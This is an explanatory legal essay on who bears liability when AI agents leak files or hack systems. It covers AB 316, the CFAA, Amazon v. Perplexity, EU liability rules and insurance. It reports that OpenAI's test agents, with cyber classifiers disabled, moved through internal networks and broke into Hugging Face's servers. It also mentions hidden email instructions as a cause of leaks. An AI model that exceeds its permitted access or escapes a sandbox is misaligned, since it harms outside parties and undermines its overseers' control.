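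Courts have sometimes required defendants to account for an injury when the plaintiff could not show who caused it. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and a pellet hit his eye, but nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder, and the same court let him call on the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain the injury.

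The victim of an AI leak is in much the same position as the patient in *Ybarra*, who couldn't have seen what happened, but courts have been reluctant to extend that case far beyond hospitals. *Summers* helps the victim only if every defendant was careless. If the harness dropped an instruction and the model behaved as well as anyone could expect, the model's developer wasn't careless in the way the second hunter was.

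Failure rates may help a claimant who has no trace. If a newer model would have prevented at least 20 of every 30 leaks, as in the earlier example of a company comparing two models, using the old one was more likely than not a cause of any particular leak. Some American courts have accepted similar arithmetic in drug and chemical cases when exposure more than doubled the risk. The claimant would still need to know which version was running, obtain the test results, and show that continuing to use the old model was careless.

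### What California's AB 316 takes away

AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell presents the law as a way to ensure accountability when AI causes harm (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

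The defendant keeps every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or company. If an assistant sends a payroll file to a stranger, the employer can't excuse itself by saying the assistant chose the address. It can still argue that someone with a stolen password sent the file, that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that the builder's harness attached the wrong document.

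The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted", and it is very narrow for disputes about origin because a company barred from blaming the model may still blame the model's developer. AB 316 prevents defendants from shifting blame to a model that has no money, but it does not help a court choose among them. The claimant must still prove negligence or some other wrong.

Courts may find the foreseeability defence awkward to apply. A judge will have to allow the argument that nobody could have predicted what the agents would do, while refusing the similar argument that the agents did it on their own.

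### Intent, and who "accessed" the computer

The main federal anti-hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a civil claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face probably meets most of this test, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it. The Indian Express reports that several law firms have noted that no court has yet decided how to determine intent when a program rather than a person causes an intrusion.

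Treating an AI agent as its user's instrument makes it easier to show that the company using it acted, but harder to show intent, because an instrument has no intentions that a court could attribute to the company. The claimant then has to rely on what the staff knew. OpenAI's responders knew in late June that agents were moving through the company's own network, and the company restarted its tests on July 7. That may be good evidence of recklessness, but it isn't evidence that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's servers.

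In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the parties disputed who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity sells Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop for users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, while the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't welcome, and Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, in March 2026.

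The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court cancelled the order on August 4 (August 5 in some reports). It reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user had accessed Amazon. It reached the same result under California's computer-access statute. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users of such a browser criminals. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's warning, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, which includes negligence.

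The ruling depends heavily on which machine sent the request. Ropes & Gray advises that the result might differ for an agent that contacts another company's servers directly. Two products could therefore do the same shopping for the same customer, but the "access" would be the customer's in one case and the agent provider's in the other. Which machine sent the request seems a poor guide to fault, though a court can at least establish it without knowing why the agent acted as it did. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead.

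The same reasoning would help Hugging Face, although intent would remain the obstacle. OpenAI ran the agents itself, with no separate customer, so if the agents were tools, OpenAI was their only user.

In the Perplexity case, the appeals court left its August ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's accusation that Perplexity wrongly told the appeals court its servers did not contact Amazon directly. If they did, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on December 1 that a federal judge had trimmed the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

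### The suits against OpenAI

Hugging Face has said it has no plans to sue, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on September 29, 2026. The complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone or something else to do so. The language about causing access comes from the California statute and makes it easier to hold a company liable when its agents gained the access. LASST also cites AB 316 to counter any argument that the agents acted alone.

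However, AB 316 can't establish the knowledge that the hacking statute requires. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports allegations that OpenAI disabled its cyber classifiers and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. OpenAI has admitted disabling the classifiers. But both allegations describe carelessness better than knowledge, because by OpenAI's account its staff learned of the intrusion only after it had ended.

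LASST must also show that it has standing to sue. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that, as far as LASST knows, no AI agent has hacked LASST itself. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and says that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. This argument might succeed, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that staff time diverted to counter an unlawful practice can be enough to sue under that law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even if LASST won everything it asked for, Hugging Face would still bear its own loss, because LASST is seeking an order to stop such intrusions and the Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide damages.

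Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Dickinson Wright, Florida relies on consumer protection law. It wants the court to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable, and from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. A state that sues over misleading safety claims doesn't have to trace any particular leak to its source, which helps considerably when the defendant holds the records. As of November 9, Dickinson Wright described both suits as pending. Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta.

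### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Companies that run agents would be liable if they knowingly run one that "recklessly causes" hacking damage. In the newspaper article quoted by MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley attributes the recklessness to the user who deploys the agent, which makes more sense than asking whether a program was reckless.

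The bill would largely remove the problem of intent for developers. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing about it, and the dispute would instead be over whether the sandbox was a reasonable safeguard. That would still depend on facts that OpenAI holds, though its published report already discloses many of them. Because the bill concerns hacking, it would probably do little for someone whose accountant's assistant emailed a file to the wrong person.

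Congress had not passed the bill by November 9. Its prospects look uncertain. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and with the White House, which prefer voluntary commitments.

### The European rules

The European Union has done more to shift the burden of proof. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so its effect on AI failures can still only be inferred from the text. The Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways.

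A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

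The most important rule for disputed origins applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court presumes it. This would change little in an American court, where "more likely than not" is already the standard, but it matters in countries such as Germany, where judges must normally be fully convinced. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

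The Directive covers security failures only within narrow limits. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. The preamble excludes claims for a breach of privacy alone. The Directive may therefore apply if an assistant deletes someone's family photographs, but probably not if it sends them to a stranger.

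A second European Commission proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was introduced in 2022 and withdrawn in 2025. It would have covered negligence more generally and let a court presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The withdrawal matters most for claims against deployers, because the product rules are aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain.

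The EU's AI Act should eventually produce better records. It requires high-risk systems to generate automatic logs, which providers and deployers must normally keep for at least six months. It also requires serious incidents to be reported, usually within 15 days. Sardianos and colleagues note that a company has to report when a causal link is established or reasonably likely, which is a lower standard than proof. They also object that these duties are designed for an operator who controls its own logs. When agents from several organisations work together, there may be no party that holds the whole record.

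An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Once those duties apply, missing logs could also help a claimant under the product rules, because the Directive's preamble counts the lack of legally required logging as a breach of a safety rule. But an ordinary mail assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so neither Act would require its deployer to keep a trace.

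### A leaked file and no trace

Suppose a small accountancy firm uses an email assistant that a software company built on another company's model. The assistant sends one client's tax file to a stranger, who uses it to steal $60,000 from the client. The firm had never switched on logging, and the model's developer deleted the input under a zero-retention contract. The cause might have been a hidden instruction in an email, a harness that attached the wrong file, a mistake by the model, or permissions that the firm had set too broadly.

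In California, the client would do best to sue the firm for negligence. She can argue that it should have limited who the assistant could write to, or required a person to approve each attachment. Either precaution would probably have stopped the leak whatever its origin, so she doesn't need to know what that was. AB 316 prevents the firm from arguing in response that the assistant acted alone. If she sues the builder or the developer, she has to show what was wrong with that company's part, and no record shows this.

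The missing trace does little to help her case against the firm. American courts penalise a party that loses evidence it had a duty to preserve for a lawsuit. In federal court, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. A log that the firm never kept doesn't count as lost evidence, so the firm is in much less trouble than if it had kept one and deleted it after the client complained.

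The builder and the developer benefit most when there is no full trace. In California, each defendant at fault can be made to pay the whole financial loss, and a defendant who wants others to share it has to prove that they were at fault too. The firm may therefore pay all $60,000, whereas with a full trace a jury might have put 70% of the fault on the builder, leaving the firm to pay $18,000. The missing log could thus cost the firm $42,000. The Indian Express compares such claims to a shop's claim against a manufacturer after a customer sues the shop over a faulty product. The shop can usually show the court the product, but without a log the firm has no comparable evidence. The firm's contract may also rule out the claim. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

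In the EU, the client would probably start with the General Data Protection Regulation. She has to prove that a breach of the Regulation caused her loss. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was appropriate. The firm avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the loss. It could use its settings and written policies as evidence, but if it kept no trace, it will struggle to show that those settings were in force or that the fault lay elsewhere. A firm that pays in full can recover a share from another company responsible for the same data processing, but it needs evidence for that too.

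The new Directive would apply only if the client suffered harm it covers, such as a medically recognised anxiety disorder. She could then claim against the builder as manufacturer and the developer as the maker of a defective component. She could not normally claim against the firm, because it only used the product. Sending a tax file to a stranger looks like an obvious malfunction, though the builder might blame the firm's settings. The builder has to disclose only evidence it holds, so the court couldn't presume a defect merely because the firm had kept no trace. The court could still presume one if a defect was likely but excessively difficult to prove.

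If both companies are liable, each owes the client the full amount and can seek a contribution from the other. Neither can reduce what it owes her by blaming the stranger who planted an instruction or the firm's careless settings. The two companies could then have to pay for the firm's missing record, even though they had no power to keep that record themselves.

### Insurance exclusions

The firm's insurance may not cover the loss, because some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Others have drafted broader exclusions. Cyber policies may still cover a leak, depending on their wording.

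When a firm's insurance policy excludes losses from AI, the firm would rather tell its insurer that an employee chose the wrong settings, even if it told its client that the assistant was at fault. American insurers generally have to prove that an exclusion applies, so this may be the one dispute in which the firm benefits from the missing trace. The benefit may be small, because an exclusion for any loss "arising out of" AI could apply whichever part of the assistant failed.

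### Whether the loss should follow the record

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing accident costs on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. Suppose the builder sells its assistant to 400 firms, which together suffer two leaks a year costing $100,000 each, so each firm's expected loss is $500 a year. If checking recipients would cost each firm $800 a year, hardly any firms would do it, even if they were liable. If the builder could add the check for every firm for $50,000, making it liable for the $200,000 a year in losses would probably lead it to do so.

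The same argument applies to record-keeping. Under the ordinary burden of proof, a company that logs nothing can be better off than a competitor that exposes its own mistake by keeping careful logs. Placing the loss on whoever could easily have kept the record removes that advantage. It also spares the victim, who had no way of keeping one. Hawley defends his bill on similar grounds, predicting that companies that expect to pay will train their agents more carefully. But his principle, "if you break it, you pay for it", works only when someone can identify who caused the failure.

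Such a rule can punish the wrong party. The accountancy firm may have left logging off to protect its clients' privacy, and would then pay for a flaw in the model, leaving the developer with less reason to fix it. Large companies also keep better records than small ones, so the losses would tend to fall on those least able to bear them. And it may be impossible to say who could have prevented a particular leak at the lowest cost without knowing how it happened, which the missing record would have shown.

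The last point is less damaging than it looks, because a court can ask who could most cheaply prevent leaks of this general kind. The others are good reasons to treat the victim's claim differently from the companies' claims against one another. When a victim sues a company, it seems fair to presume the company was at fault if it could have kept a record and the victim could not. Between companies, fault should be presumed only against one that failed to keep a record it had a legal or contractual duty to keep. Otherwise a developer could sell an assistant with logging switched off and then blame a six-person accountancy firm for not switching it on.
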